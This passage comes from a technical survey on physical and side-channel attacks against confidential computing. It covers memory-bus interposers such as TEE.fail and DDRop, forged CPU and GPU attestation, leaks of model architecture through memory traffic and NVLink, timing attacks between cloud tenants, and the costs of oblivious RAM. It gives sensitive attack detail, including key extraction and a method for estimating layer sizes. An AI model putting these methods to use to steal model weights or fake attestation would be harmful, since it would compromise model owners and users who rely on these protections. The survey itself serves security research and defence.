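With this method, the researchers extracted a key that Intel's system uses to certify other attestation keys. The server was fully up to date, so Intel's checks gave no warning. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign reports for unprotected software, without the interposer device or that server. One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, according to Goodin (2025) in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

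Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from the enclave of a blockchain application, and signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have prevented either attack. Zen 5 processors stop the operator's software from reading the ciphertext of protected memory, but the ciphertext still crosses the wires to the memory.

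### DDRop

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, is the first interposer attack to interfere with DDR5 traffic rather than only observe it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a small board of switches that runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. The parts cost $159 per device for a batch of ten, not counting assembly or research.

DDR5 sends commands differently from DDR4, which makes Battering RAM's method impractical. DDRop introduces an error into a write command and blocks the warning the memory module would send back. The module discards the faulty command, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

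After a brief visit to install the device, the attacker does everything in software. They must control the BIOS (which starts the computer) and either the operating system or the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines). A cloud company normally controls all of these.

The attack on TDX targets the tables that show which parts of physical memory a virtual machine may use. Trusted Intel software clears each new table before use. De Meulemeester and colleagues discarded the writes that should have cleared it, leaving ciphertext they had prepared earlier. The processor decrypted this into table entries of their choice, which gave their virtual machine access to any address in the server's memory.

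In one attack, the researchers used this access to read a victim's data by corrupting the encrypted settings of the victim's virtual machine. The corrupted settings decrypt to random values, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, and the chance of success within five attempts is about 97%. In debug mode, the hypervisor can copy the machine's memory unencrypted. The researchers then restored the original settings, and the victim continued to run with no sign of a change.

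To fool a remote customer, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced the record of its software with that of a trusted machine. The processor then produced a report with a genuine signature but false information.

After Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported that Intel had pointed to its multi-key memory encryption as extra protection. DDRop shows that even TDX's optional mode with stronger, cryptographic checks against altered data offers only partial protection. The mode blocks the theft of the victim's memory, because the attacker's machine and the victim's use different keys, but it doesn't block the false attestation, in which the attacker changes only data encrypted under their own machine's key.

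### How stolen processor keys undermined trust in GPUs

Some cloud services run language models on Nvidia GPUs that have their own confidential computing features. A customer may check one attestation report from the processor and another from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues defeated both checks without probing the GPU's memory.

The researchers forged the processor's report with the stolen Intel key. They didn't own a GPU, according to their website, which Goodin quotes, and they used a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Nvidia's reports didn't identify the virtual machine that was using the GPU, so the customer couldn't tell that the two reports came from unrelated machines.

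The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's software for helping developers run applications in TDX virtual machines. A notebook program and a front end for a language model both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. A user could have typed private questions into the chatbot believing the operator couldn't read them.

The stolen key came from one processor, but the damage spread further because remote customers don't know which keys an attacker has stolen. Each server has its own key, so a customer who learned of a theft could reject that key, but otherwise couldn't tell a false report from a true one. Keysight calls this type of attack "Break Once, Run Everywhere".

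A company that owns a secret model faces the same problem if it stores the model in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only to servers that pass attestation. An attacker with a forged attestation report would receive the key and could read the architecture and weights directly. The researchers demonstrated the false attestation but did not use it to steal a model.

### Would the same probes reveal an architecture?

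A probe on server memory is useful to someone who just wants the architecture only when the model's traffic crosses the memory bus. This happens when the model runs on the server's processor, or when a GPU has too little memory and some of the weights stay in host memory. In an ordinary GPU service, weights may pass through host memory while the model loads, which could reveal the model's total size, but the feature maps and later reads of the weights stay on the GPU's side.

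Small networks may not produce much traffic even on a processor, because the memory bus carries only data that isn't in the cache, as Lee, Jung and colleagues note. ResNet-18's 11.7 million weights take up about 47 MB at four bytes each. The largest fifth-generation Xeon processors have 320 MB of cache, so the weights and feature maps could stay on the chip from one image to the next. An attacker could flush the cache, as in TEE.fail, but this would also distort the run times.

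An attacker who watches only one of a server's 16 memory channels can still estimate the size of a layer. AlexNet's second layer, for example, has 614,400 weights. At two bytes per weight, they fill 19,200 memory blocks of 64 bytes. If the server spreads these blocks evenly, 1,200 cross each channel, and the attacker can multiply that count by 16 to recover the total. Miscounting by one block would change the estimate by only 512 weights, less than 0.1%. This wouldn't work if the server spread the blocks unevenly and the attacker didn't know the layout.

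The recording doesn't have to be long either. If a language model has eight billion weights at two bytes each, the processor has to read nearly all 16 GB to produce one token for one user. One channel would carry a sixteenth of this, about 1 GB, in 15.6 million reads. At eight bytes for the address and time of each read, the recording for one token would take up about 125 MB.

A logic analyzer may need more space because it can store a sample for every clock cycle, even when no command is present. Eight modules of DDR5-4800, a common speed, can together deliver about 307 GB a second, so reading the weights would take at least 52 milliseconds, or 125 million clock cycles. An analyzer with room for fewer samples would have to record the memory traffic for a token in parts. Slowing the memory makes each signal easier to capture but doesn't reduce the number of samples, since the reads still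 take the same number of cycles.

TEE.fail's equipment could provide useful evidence about an architecture if it could record continuously for long enough. This is harder than what the researchers did, because they chose a few small pieces of data and timed their recordings around them. A network's traffic is spread across many layers, and on a shared server it mixes with traffic from other programs. DDRop's device wouldn't help because its switches discard writes and don't record traffic.

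An attacker with this much control over a server might not need a probe. Through the operating system, the attacker can use page faults, as in *SparSEEty*, to learn which parts of memory a protected program uses. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that uses this kind of software control to collect partial traces of memory accesses, then recovers weights and biases from them. It needed fewer runs than an older method based on the network's outputs, which took around 100 runs per weight. The software method gives coarser addresses than a bus probe, but it costs nothing to install and can work on data that never leaves the cache.

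DDRop's ability to copy protected memory is an even greater threat to a model running in a TDX virtual machine in the default mode, because the copy would contain the weights and the program that uses them. The architecture attacks are more relevant where encryption keeps the contents secret but an attacker can still record the addresses.

### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD accept the technical findings but say their products were never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, but does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Nvidia told Goodin that physical security and controls such as TDX reduce the risk to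 its GPUs.

The researchers reply that many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. An operator in such a network can open its own server in private. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". Schneier (2025) agrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is part of what these products are supposed to protect against.

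The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or other customers, because those providers have strict physical security. The position is much less reassuring to someone who fears the provider, since its technicians can open the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access under a government order. Goodin found more than a dozen organizations whose public descriptions of the protection were confusing, misleading or false, so many customers probably don't know about the exclusion.

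Existing processors can't get a complete fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, which alters some of a processor's behavior after sale. Early versions of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption that changed with every write, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes. Servers may need to protect a terabyte or more, and Intel told Goodin that full protection would significantly increase the cost of running them.

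Software can make some secrets harder to recognize by storing a changing counter beside each piece of data, so that the ciphertext doesn't repeat. Other defenses try to establish who physically controls the server. Some services now check that a machine is in a trusted data center or accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organization endorse the machine in addition to the chip's own attestation. A false endorsement or a dishonest employee could still defeat these checks.

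Encryption with full freshness would prevent an attacker from building a dictionary or replaying old data, but it would still leave the addresses readable.

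## Memory inside the package and encrypted links in data-centre GPUs

TEE.fail and DDRop relied on the sockets that hold server memory. Nvidia's data-center GPUs keep their memory in the same package as the processor, with no socket and no exposed wires on the board. To record the memory traffic, an attacker would have to open the package, which would probably destroy it.

Other traffic still leaves the package for the host computer, other GPUs or the network. Nvidia's newer GPUs can encrypt most of this traffic. That would stop an attack like Hermes from reading the weights, but it doesn't hide how much data moves or when.

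### How high-bandwidth memory is built

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory chips, often eight or twelve, on top of a chip that handles communication. Vertical wires run through the stack. Several stacks sit beside the processor on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wires between the stacks and the processor. This layer is unrelated to the probing devices that are also called interposers. Some newer packages use small silicon bridges instead of an interposer.

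Wires can be much finer on silicon than on a circuit board, so each stack can have many more of them. The table compares a common DDR5 module with single HBM stacks running at the top speeds in the original standards from JEDEC, the industry body for memory.

| | DDR5-4800 module | HBM3 stack | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lines | 64 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Gigabits per second on each line | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8 |
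| Gigabytes per second in total | 38 | 819 | 2,048 |
| Distance between contacts | 0.85 mm | under 0.1 mm | under 0.1 mm |
| Connection | socket | bonded inside the package | bonded inside the package |

Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, has 80 GB of HBM3 in the same package as the GPU chip. The five memory stacks have 5,120 data lines in total. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists 288 GB of HBM3e, a faster version, for each GPU in a server from the later Blackwell generation. AMD and Google build their AI chips in a similar way, with 288 GB of HBM in the package of AMD's Instinct MI355X and 192 GB in that of Google's Ironwood.

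### What a prober would have to do

The wires between the GPU and its memory run underneath the chips. An attacker would have to remove the cooler, cut through the package without breaking the wires, attach probes to lines a few micrometers wide or less, and then keep the GPU running at full speed. A probe changes the electrical behavior of a wire and can corrupt its signals. An H100 can also give off 700 watts of heat, so it can't run for long without its cooler.

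Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) treat such attacks as out of scope in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing first released as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They say that the dense wiring and protective layers make probing difficult and likely to damage the chip permanently.

Reaching even one memory channel on a working GPU is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the number of wires. HBM3 divides each stack into 16 channels, each with its own address wires, so an H100's five stacks have 80 channels. But if the GPU spread its data evenly across them, an attacker could estimate a layer's size from one channel, as on a server with 16 channels.

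Specialists can work inside chips. Lee, Ashok and colleagues describe microprobing, which can read values from a chip's internal wires, and removing a chip's layers one at a time to photograph its circuits. Removing the layers destroys the chip and can't record live traffic.

The probing experiments in the earlier sections targeted memory modules or PCIe, so none captured live HBM traffic. Jain and colleagues warn that hardware probing could recover unencrypted weights from HBM, but they infer this from the GPUs' design rather than from recorded traffic. The attack remains undemonstrated, though a laboratory with expensive equipment and several GPUs it can risk destroying might succeed.

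Cooling the memory and reading it after a shutdown would also be harder than with ordinary modules. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* mentions this attack as a risk for designs that leave GPU memory unencrypted. An attacker can't unplug an HBM stack and move it to another computer, and in confidential mode the GPU wipes its memory during a reset before making it visible to the host.

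### Isolated but not encrypted

On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, confidential computing controls what can read HBM but doesn't encrypt its contents, according to Jain and colleagues. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region. A firewall blocks the host from reading this region, and the circuits that copy data out of it encrypt the data first.

Gu and colleagues tested a related barrier by trying to read the H100's control registers, which hold settings and status information, from the host. Of about 4.2 million reads in each mode, 7.94% returned a nonzero value in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. The 1,042 values still readable in confidential mode might still matter, but Nvidia doesn't document most of them.

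Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and its JTAG debugging port. Hu and colleagues relied on those counters for DeepSniffer, so an attacker couldn't repeat that experiment on a protected GPU. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but the GPU's attestation report shows when this mode is active.

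Nvidia (2025) states in its August release notes that confidential mode encrypts the traffic between the GPU and memory of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. This card uses graphics memory outside the GPU package, with a bandwidth of about 1.6 terabytes a second, so encryption is possible at high speed. Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. This may be true of the fastest Blackwell GPUs, which move about five times as much data per second and could be slowed much more.

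Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that protection in the newer Vera Rubin generation covers GPU memory across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, but it doesn't specify whether the HBM contents are encrypted or only isolated.

Nvidia offers one confidential mode for AI companies that run their own software on dedicated machines in someone else's data center. This mode treats the owner of the machines as untrusted. Yet Nvidia's white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats it covers, and the owner has the most time and opportunity to attempt one. The customer therefore relies on the package being hard to open, as well as on the firewall.

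### Graphics memory on the circuit board

The GDDR memory on most workstation and gaming cards has no socket either, but it is easier to reach than HBM because the wires and contacts are larger and the attacker doesn't have to cut into the GPU package.

Encrypting this traffic, as the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition does, would hide the weights and feature maps but might not hide the architecture. Nvidia's release notes don't mention encrypting addresses. If the card sends addresses in readable form, as standard memory requires, the methods that work on encrypted accelerators could still apply. But its GDDR7 memory is much faster than the GDDR5 in DeepSniffer's test system, so recording the traffic would require better equipment.

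### What still leaves the package

A GPU has to receive a model before running it, and large models often need several GPUs. The table shows the main routes out of the package and how Nvidia protected them in confidential mode as of August 2025.

| Route | What it carries | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe to the host | weights during loading, programs, inputs and results | encrypted | encrypted |
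| NVLink to other GPUs | feature maps and partial results | not encrypted | encrypted |
| Network to other servers | requests, results and parts of large models | software must encrypt it | software must encrypt it |
| Host memory used for offloading | weights or stored conversation data that don't fit in HBM | encrypted by the processor | encrypted by the processor |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* likewise describes encrypted NVLink traffic on Blackwell. Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic, so when a model is split across GPUs, someone who tapped the links between them could read the data itself. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to performance.

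GPUs often use GPUDirect RDMA to exchange data with a network card without going through the host's memory. Nvidia's release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. A service using confidential computing therefore has to send network data through the host, where ordinary network encryption can protect it.

Offloading gives an attacker an easier target. When HBM is full, a service may keep some weights or part of the KV cache in host memory. That data crosses the memory bus that TEE.fail and DDRop attacked. For example, a 140 GB model has at least 60 GB of weights that don't fit on an 80 GB GPU. If the host sent those 60 GB to the GPU for every token, an observer could record the offloaded layers repeatedly without opening the GPU package.

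### How the links are encrypted

A protected GPU normally can't read the memory of the virtual machine that uses it, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data, checks that nobody has changed it, decrypts it and stores it in HBM. Results return the same way. Anyone can read the bounce buffer, but it contains only encrypted data.

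The encryption avoids the repeated ciphertexts that weaken server memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU and driver change a number called the initialization vector for every message. If the host sends the same weights twice, the two ciphertexts differ, so an attacker can't build a dictionary of ciphertexts. Both sides also count the messages, so the GPU rejects replayed messages.

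Blackwell supports a faster alternative, PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), in which circuits at each end of the link encrypt the traffic. The processor must support IDE too. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's driver version 590 still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux added initial support for IDE in February 2026.

All of this protection depends on attestation, which an attacker can fake with stolen processor keys, as TEE.fail showed.

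### What sizes reveal

The encryption method, AES-GCM, produces ciphertext as long as the original data, plus a short tag for detecting alterations. An observer who can separate one transfer from the next can therefore measure the size of each. PCIe packet headers are also normally readable, because switches need them to route the traffic.

Llama 3 8B, a public language model from Meta, shows what these sizes could reveal. It has 32 layers and stores each weight in two bytes. Each layer contains seven large matrices:

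| Matrices | Dimensions | Bytes in each |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 |
| Keys and values | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| Three in the feed-forward network | 4,096 × 14,336 | 117,440,512 |

If the host sent each matrix separately, an observer would see the same seven sizes 32 times and could count the layers. At two bytes per weight, a matrix of 33,554,432 bytes has 16,777,216 weights, which is 4,096², so the observer could also guess the model's width. The other sizes would then give the remaining dimensions.

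Real software may combine matrices or split them into equal pieces. If every transfer were the same size, the observer would learn only the model's total size, about 16 GB. This calculation shows what an encrypted link could leak, not what anyone has recovered from one.

NVLink traffic could reveal the architecture while the model is running. A common way to split a transformer gives each GPU part of every matrix. The GPUs then exchange and combine their partial results twice per layer, after attention and after the feed-forward network. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 would need 160 of these exchanges for each token, and each partial result would contain 8,192 values, or 16,384 bytes. An observer who could separate the exchanges could estimate the number of layers by halving the count per token, and the width from their size.

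Encryption wouldn't necessarily hide either number. The GPUs may divide each exchange into several steps, and a busy service processes many tokens together, so the observer would have to account for both. NVLink runs across a circuit board in an eight-GPU server and through cables in larger systems, which makes it easier to reach than HBM. But it's fast, at 1.8 terabytes a second for each Blackwell GPU. An attacker may not need a probe, since *NVBleed* (2025) presents side-channel attacks on Nvidia's GPU-to-GPU links.

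### Measurements from a protected GPU

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in an H100 running in confidential mode by examining the messages that the driver exchanges with the processor that manages the GPU. The contents were encrypted, but some of the metadata was readable, including counters and the number of parts in each message. A message with several parts often reveals what type of command it contains.

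They also timed 4,394 transfers of between 8 and 4,096 bytes, which carried control messages rather than the model's weights. Transfers of up to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but could not measure their exact sizes.

Another leak comes from the commands that erase GPU memory after a program releases it. The driver signs these commands but doesn't encrypt them, so an attacker can read them but not alter them. They probably show how much memory the program released, which an attacker could use to roughly estimate the model's size.

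Nvidia's code for sending weights and launching kernels is private, so the researchers couldn't inspect it and offer only "reasoned speculation" about how it protects the weights and kernels. They didn't reconstruct a model, and no published attack appears to have reconstructed one from an encrypted GPU link.

Encryption would make it harder for an attacker trying to repeat DeepSniffer to recognize the PCIe messages that Hu and colleagues proposed using to time each kernel. With HBM, the attacker would also lack the memory traffic.

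The time between tokens is harder to hide, because a model's results have to return to the host and even an encrypted link may reveal when each token is ready. The July 2026 attack on Llama models used only this kind of timing to produce its short list of architectures. On a link that carries many users' requests, the attacker would first have to work out how many requests the model was processing together.

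### Timing attacks by other customers

Some attackers can measure traffic without physical access. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied servers where different customers rent separate GPUs. The GPUs don't share HBM, but they all use the host's memory. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own data from host memory and measures the delay. When a model on another GPU writes to host memory, the attacker's reads take longer.

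The delay depends mainly on how many pages of memory the victim uses. Song and colleagues kept the victim's traffic at 4 GB a second and changed only the number of pages. The attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim used a large area of memory, and no longer when it used a small one. They traced the effect to the tables that translate a GPU's memory addresses. When the victim uses many pages, the hardware has to look up more entries in these tables, which are also in host memory.

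The attacker could use this to estimate the length of a language model's responses. Across five models, the estimates ranked responses by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Because refusals are often short, the attacker could also detect refusals from some models, with up to 95.5% accuracy when refusals and normal answers were weighted equally.

The attack needs a model that steadily writes data to host memory. It didn't work on vLLM and LMCache, a widely used combination of serving programs, when their transfers came in short bursts. Even with suitable models, the complete attack failed on about a third of new runs. Giving customers separate memory controllers removed almost all of the signal.

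Encryption alone wouldn't remove these delays, because they don't depend on the data's contents. But a protected GPU sends its data through a bounce buffer, and if that buffer reuses a small set of pages, the victim would touch fewer pages and the signal might become too weak to use.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes another attack, which can identify the model running on Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. When the GPU uses a page of processor memory often enough, the driver moves that page to HBM. The attacker triggers such moves for their own pages and times them. Another customer's activity delays the moves because the attacker and that customer rely on the same driver.

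The attacker identified known programs and language models with around 90% accuracy or better, and estimated how many tokens a model had processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The attack worked even when Nvidia's partitioning feature gave the two customers separate parts of the GPU. As with EZClone, the attacker recognizes a model from a known list and doesn't reconstruct a new one.

Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider the leak a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. The measurements are coarse, but an attacker can still use them to identify which public model a company uses.

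### Flaws in the PCIe encryption standard

In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* described three flaws in the standard for hardware link encryption. All three could make a device accept old or incorrect data:

- A missing check could let an attacker change the order of packets without the receiver noticing.
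- After a request timed out, the receiver could accept the wrong reply if it had the same tag.
- When a device changed encryption keys or moved to a new user, it could still process data left over from the previous session.

An attacker would need physical or low-level access to the link. The main danger is altered data, although AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) warns that the second and third flaws could also expose data to the wrong user. AMD rated the severity of each flaw 1.8 out of 10 and said its EPYC 9005 server processors might be affected.

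The CERT Coordination Center lists AMD and Intel as affected and Nvidia as not affected. The organization behind PCIe has issued a correction, which manufacturers can apply through hardware and firmware updates. GPUs that still use bounce buffers don't depend on this standard for their encryption. The flaws concern which data a device accepts, so the correction doesn't hide packet sizes or timing.

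## Hiding addresses with oblivious RAM and smart memory

Encryption hides what a chip stores in memory but not where, so an observer can still see when the chip reads back a feature map it has just written. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) removes this clue by moving data to a new random place every time the chip uses it. But in Path ORAM, a well-known and fairly simple design, reading one 64-byte block from a gigabyte of memory requires moving at least 200 blocks. Memory that can decrypt addresses itself adds far less overhead, but it requires new hardware that the processor has to trust.

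Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides memory addresses but leaves the number and timing of accesses visible. Both depend on the sizes of the layers, so hiding the addresses isn't enough to hide a network's architecture.

### What an oblivious memory hides

A memory system is oblivious if the addresses an observer sees don't depend on the addresses the program asks for. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual definition of security. For any two series of requests of the same length, no observer with realistic computing power can tell which one produced the accesses that reached the memory. The observer therefore can't learn which block the processor wants, when it last used that block, whether two requests are for the same block, or whether a request is a read or a write.

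The simplest oblivious scheme reads and rewrites the whole memory for every request. With a gigabyte of memory, that means moving a gigabyte in each direction to use 64 bytes. Goldreich and Ostrovsky, who invented ORAM in the 1980s to protect software from piracy, found much more efficient schemes.

With ORAM, the memory still receives ordinary, readable addresses, but they are useless to an observer because each block's location is random and changes after every use. Hu and colleagues describe this as encrypting the addresses, which isn't quite accurate.

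### How Path ORAM works

Path ORAM arranges memory as a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for a few blocks, usually four, and dummy blocks fill any empty slots. A path is the set of buckets from the root to a leaf.

*Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* (2017) describes the hardware version. The tree is in ordinary DRAM, and a trusted controller on the processor manages it with two private stores. The position map lists the leaf assigned to each block. The stash holds blocks that don't currently fit in the tree. A block is always either in the stash or on the path to its assigned leaf.

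Suppose a small tree has four leaves, and the processor wants block A, which the position map assigns to leaf 3.

1. The controller picks a new random leaf for A, say leaf 1, and records it in the position map.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to leaf 3, decrypts the contents and puts the real blocks in the stash.
3. It gives A to the processor, or replaces A's contents if the request is a write.
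4. It writes the same path back, placing blocks from the stash as close to the leaf as their own assigned paths allow. It fills the gaps with dummy blocks and encrypts everything afresh.

The paths to leaves 1 and 3 share only the root, so A either goes into the root bucket or stays in the stash. The next time the processor requests A, the controller reads the path to leaf 1.

The observer sees a visit to leaf 3 and then a visit to leaf 1. A second request for some other block would also have led to a random leaf. The observer sees each leaf assignment only once, after the controller has already replaced it. With 2^L leaves, every possible series of M visits has the same probability, (1/2^L)^M, whatever the program does.

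The scheme fails if the stash overflows. Stefanov and colleagues proved that with five blocks per bucket, the chance that the stash needs more than R places is at most 14 × 0.6002^R. For 100 places, this bound is about 10⁻²¹. In their experiments, four blocks per bucket were enough.

### The cost for one gigabyte

A gigabyte contains 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, blocks of 64 bytes. A tree with 2²⁴ leaves has 25 levels, so a path with four blocks at each level holds 100 blocks. The controller reads 100 blocks and writes 100 for each one the processor requests. The tree takes up about 8 GB, because most of its slots hold dummy blocks.

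The position map adds to the cost. It needs 24 bits for each block, about 50 MB in total, which is too much for most processors to keep on the chip. The controller can store the map in a second, smaller ORAM, and the map of that ORAM in a third. If each 64-byte block holds 16 positions, a request costs:

| Tree | Blocks stored | Levels | Blocks read | Blocks written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 16,777,216 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
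| Position map | 1,048,576 | 21 | 84 | 84 |
| Map of the position map | 65,536 | 17 | 68 | 68 |
| Total | | | 252 | 252 |

The last map has 65,536 entries of two bytes each, and 128 KB fits on the chip. One request has become 504 accesses.

Stefanov and colleagues found that each tree can have one fewer level in practice. With that level removed, the same calculation for 16 GB gives 576 accesses. *Palermo* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2024) also reports 576 for Path ORAM.

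### A limit on any design

Some of this cost is unavoidable. In 2018, Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, proved that the overhead of any ORAM that handles requests as they arrive must grow at least in proportion to

- log(n × r / m)

where n is the number of blocks, r is the number of bits in each, and m is the number of bits of private storage.

Their proof starts with a program that writes random data to many blocks and then reads it all back. The second half of the run has to fetch the data that the first half wrote, except for what fits in private storage, and an observer can count these repeat accesses. An ORAM has to make all programs of the same length look alike, so even a program that never reads back its data must show about as many. The same argument applies within each half of the run, each quarter and so on, until the pieces are small enough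 for their data to fit in private storage. Each round of halving adds a separate set of accesses to the total, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

The formula gives only the rate at which the number of accesses grows, so a scheme can be optimal in theory and still be slower than Path ORAM at any realistic size. In *OptORAMa*, Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues describe the first scheme to match the logarithmic limit without assuming large blocks, but they warn that it has "huge constants".

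The limit doesn't apply if the memory can do calculations for the processor, and it is much weaker if the processor has a lot of memory that the observer can't see. *BOLT* (2025) uses the second exception by treating the HBM inside an accelerator's package as unobservable. Apart from a constant, its overhead grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of blocks. For 2²⁴ blocks, the logarithm is 24 and its logarithm is about 4.6. However, *BOLT* is designed for databases that look up individual records, not for neural networks.

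### Bringing the cost down

Every path passes through the top of the tree, so a chip can reduce memory traffic by keeping the top levels in private storage. In the one-gigabyte tree, the top ten levels contain 1,023 buckets and take up about 262 KB. Keeping them on the chip leaves 15 levels in memory, which cuts the data traffic for each request from 200 blocks to 120.

Larger blocks would suit a neural network, because it reads long runs of consecutive addresses. With 4 KB blocks, a gigabyte has 2¹⁸ blocks and the tree has 19 levels, so each request moves 152 blocks. The position map shrinks to about 590 KB and may fit on the chip. If it does, the two extra trees are unnecessary and the overhead falls from a factor of 504 to 152, as long as the network uses everything in each block.

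Another design, Ring ORAM, normally reads only one block from each bucket on the path. It takes the wanted block from one bucket and dummy blocks from the others, and reshuffles the buckets from time to time. For 16 GB, this reduces the average number of accesses from 576 to 470. But Ye and colleagues found that Ring ORAM ran only about 10% faster than Path ORAM, because each step has to wait for the one before. These waits stalled memory transfers for 72.4% of the run time.

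Ye and colleagues designed Palermo to overlap steps that don't depend on each other. In simulations that included deep-learning programs, use of the available memory bandwidth rose from 21% to 59%, and programs ran 2.2 times as fast as with Ring ORAM, or 2.8 times as fast when Palermo also fetched data in advance. The researchers also designed the controller circuit and estimated its area at 5.78 square millimeters, less than 2% of the area of a recent Intel processor.

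### Where the factor of ten comes from

Hu and colleagues rejected ORAM as a defense against DeepSniffer because it increases memory traffic by "up to an astonishing 10x". That is far below the 200 blocks that basic Path ORAM moves per request, so the figure makes more sense as the slowdown of a whole program. The ObfusMem paper, whose defense is discussed below, also describes the slowdown from ORAM as roughly tenfold.

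The two numbers are compatible because an ordinary program spends only part of its time waiting for memory. If memory accounts for 5% of the run time and becomes 200 times slower, the program takes 0.95 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.95 times as long. Caches also reduce the slowdown, since the controller handles only the requests that miss the cache.

A network whose speed depends mainly on memory would slow down much more. The eight-billion-weight language model in the earlier server example needs at least 52 milliseconds to read its weights for one token. A tenfold increase in traffic would raise this minimum to half a second, and a 576-fold increase would raise it to 30 seconds. Hu and colleagues were right to call ORAM impractical for GPUs, and their figure probably understates the problem.

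### Hiding the data and hiding the design

ORAM was designed for programs whose addresses depend on secret data. A dense network processes every value and so uses the same addresses for every picture, which means ORAM would not improve the user's privacy. However, those addresses do reveal the network's architecture, which is the model owner's secret.

ORAM protects the architecture only partly, because it guarantees that two series of requests look alike only if they are the same length. An observer may therefore be able to tell apart two networks that make different numbers of requests. Stefanov and colleagues also exclude the timing and frequency of requests from their guarantee.

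Shrivastava and Sarangi list four measurements that attackers use to find a network's dimensions. ORAM hides two of them.

| Measurement | With ORAM |
|---|---|
| How many times the chip reads the same data | hidden |
| How much traffic separates a write from a later read of the same data | hidden |
| Total volume of traffic | visible |
| Time | visible |

The invented three-layer network used earlier to introduce memory traces is an example of how much the number and timing of requests can reveal. Suppose the chip uses Path ORAM, transfers each value once and pauses briefly between layers. The observer can no longer distinguish weights from feature maps or find connections between layers. But each request still accesses one path, so the observer can use the pauses to separate the layers and count 19,888 requests in the first, 29,184 in the second and 90,122 in the third.

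The observer supplied the picture and knows that it has 3,072 values. The other 16,816 requests in the first layer must be for weights and outputs. If the layer has d′ filters of width f and its output is w′ wide, then

- d′ × (w′² + 3f²) = 16,816

With the same limits on stride, padding and filter width as before, and no pooling, the only combination that fits is the real layer, which has 16 filters of 3 by 3 and a 32 by 32 output. The second layer is harder to identify. After subtracting its input, the observer is left with a combined total of 12,800 weights and outputs. The real layer has 32 filters of 3 by 3, but ten filters of 8 by 8 would give the same total.

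If the chip never paused, the observer would see only the total of 139,194 requests and the full run time, and many more networks could produce those two numbers. Hiding the architecture therefore requires a controller that sends requests at a steady rate, makes dummy accesses when no real request is waiting, and stops at a total that doesn't depend on the network. This padding adds to the overhead of ORAM.

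The same gap matters for chips that skip zeros, because HuffDuff relies on changes in the volume of traffic, which ORAM doesn't hide. The attack by Wu and colleagues on dynamically pruned networks counts the nonzero values in each channel. ORAM would be more useful against this attack, because the observer would see how many values the chip wrote but not which channels they belonged to.

Lee, Ashok and colleagues report that accelerator designers have mostly avoided ORAM because of its overhead. The designers have instead tried to disguise the dependencies and volumes directly, by adding dummy traffic and changing the layers.

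### Memory that decrypts addresses

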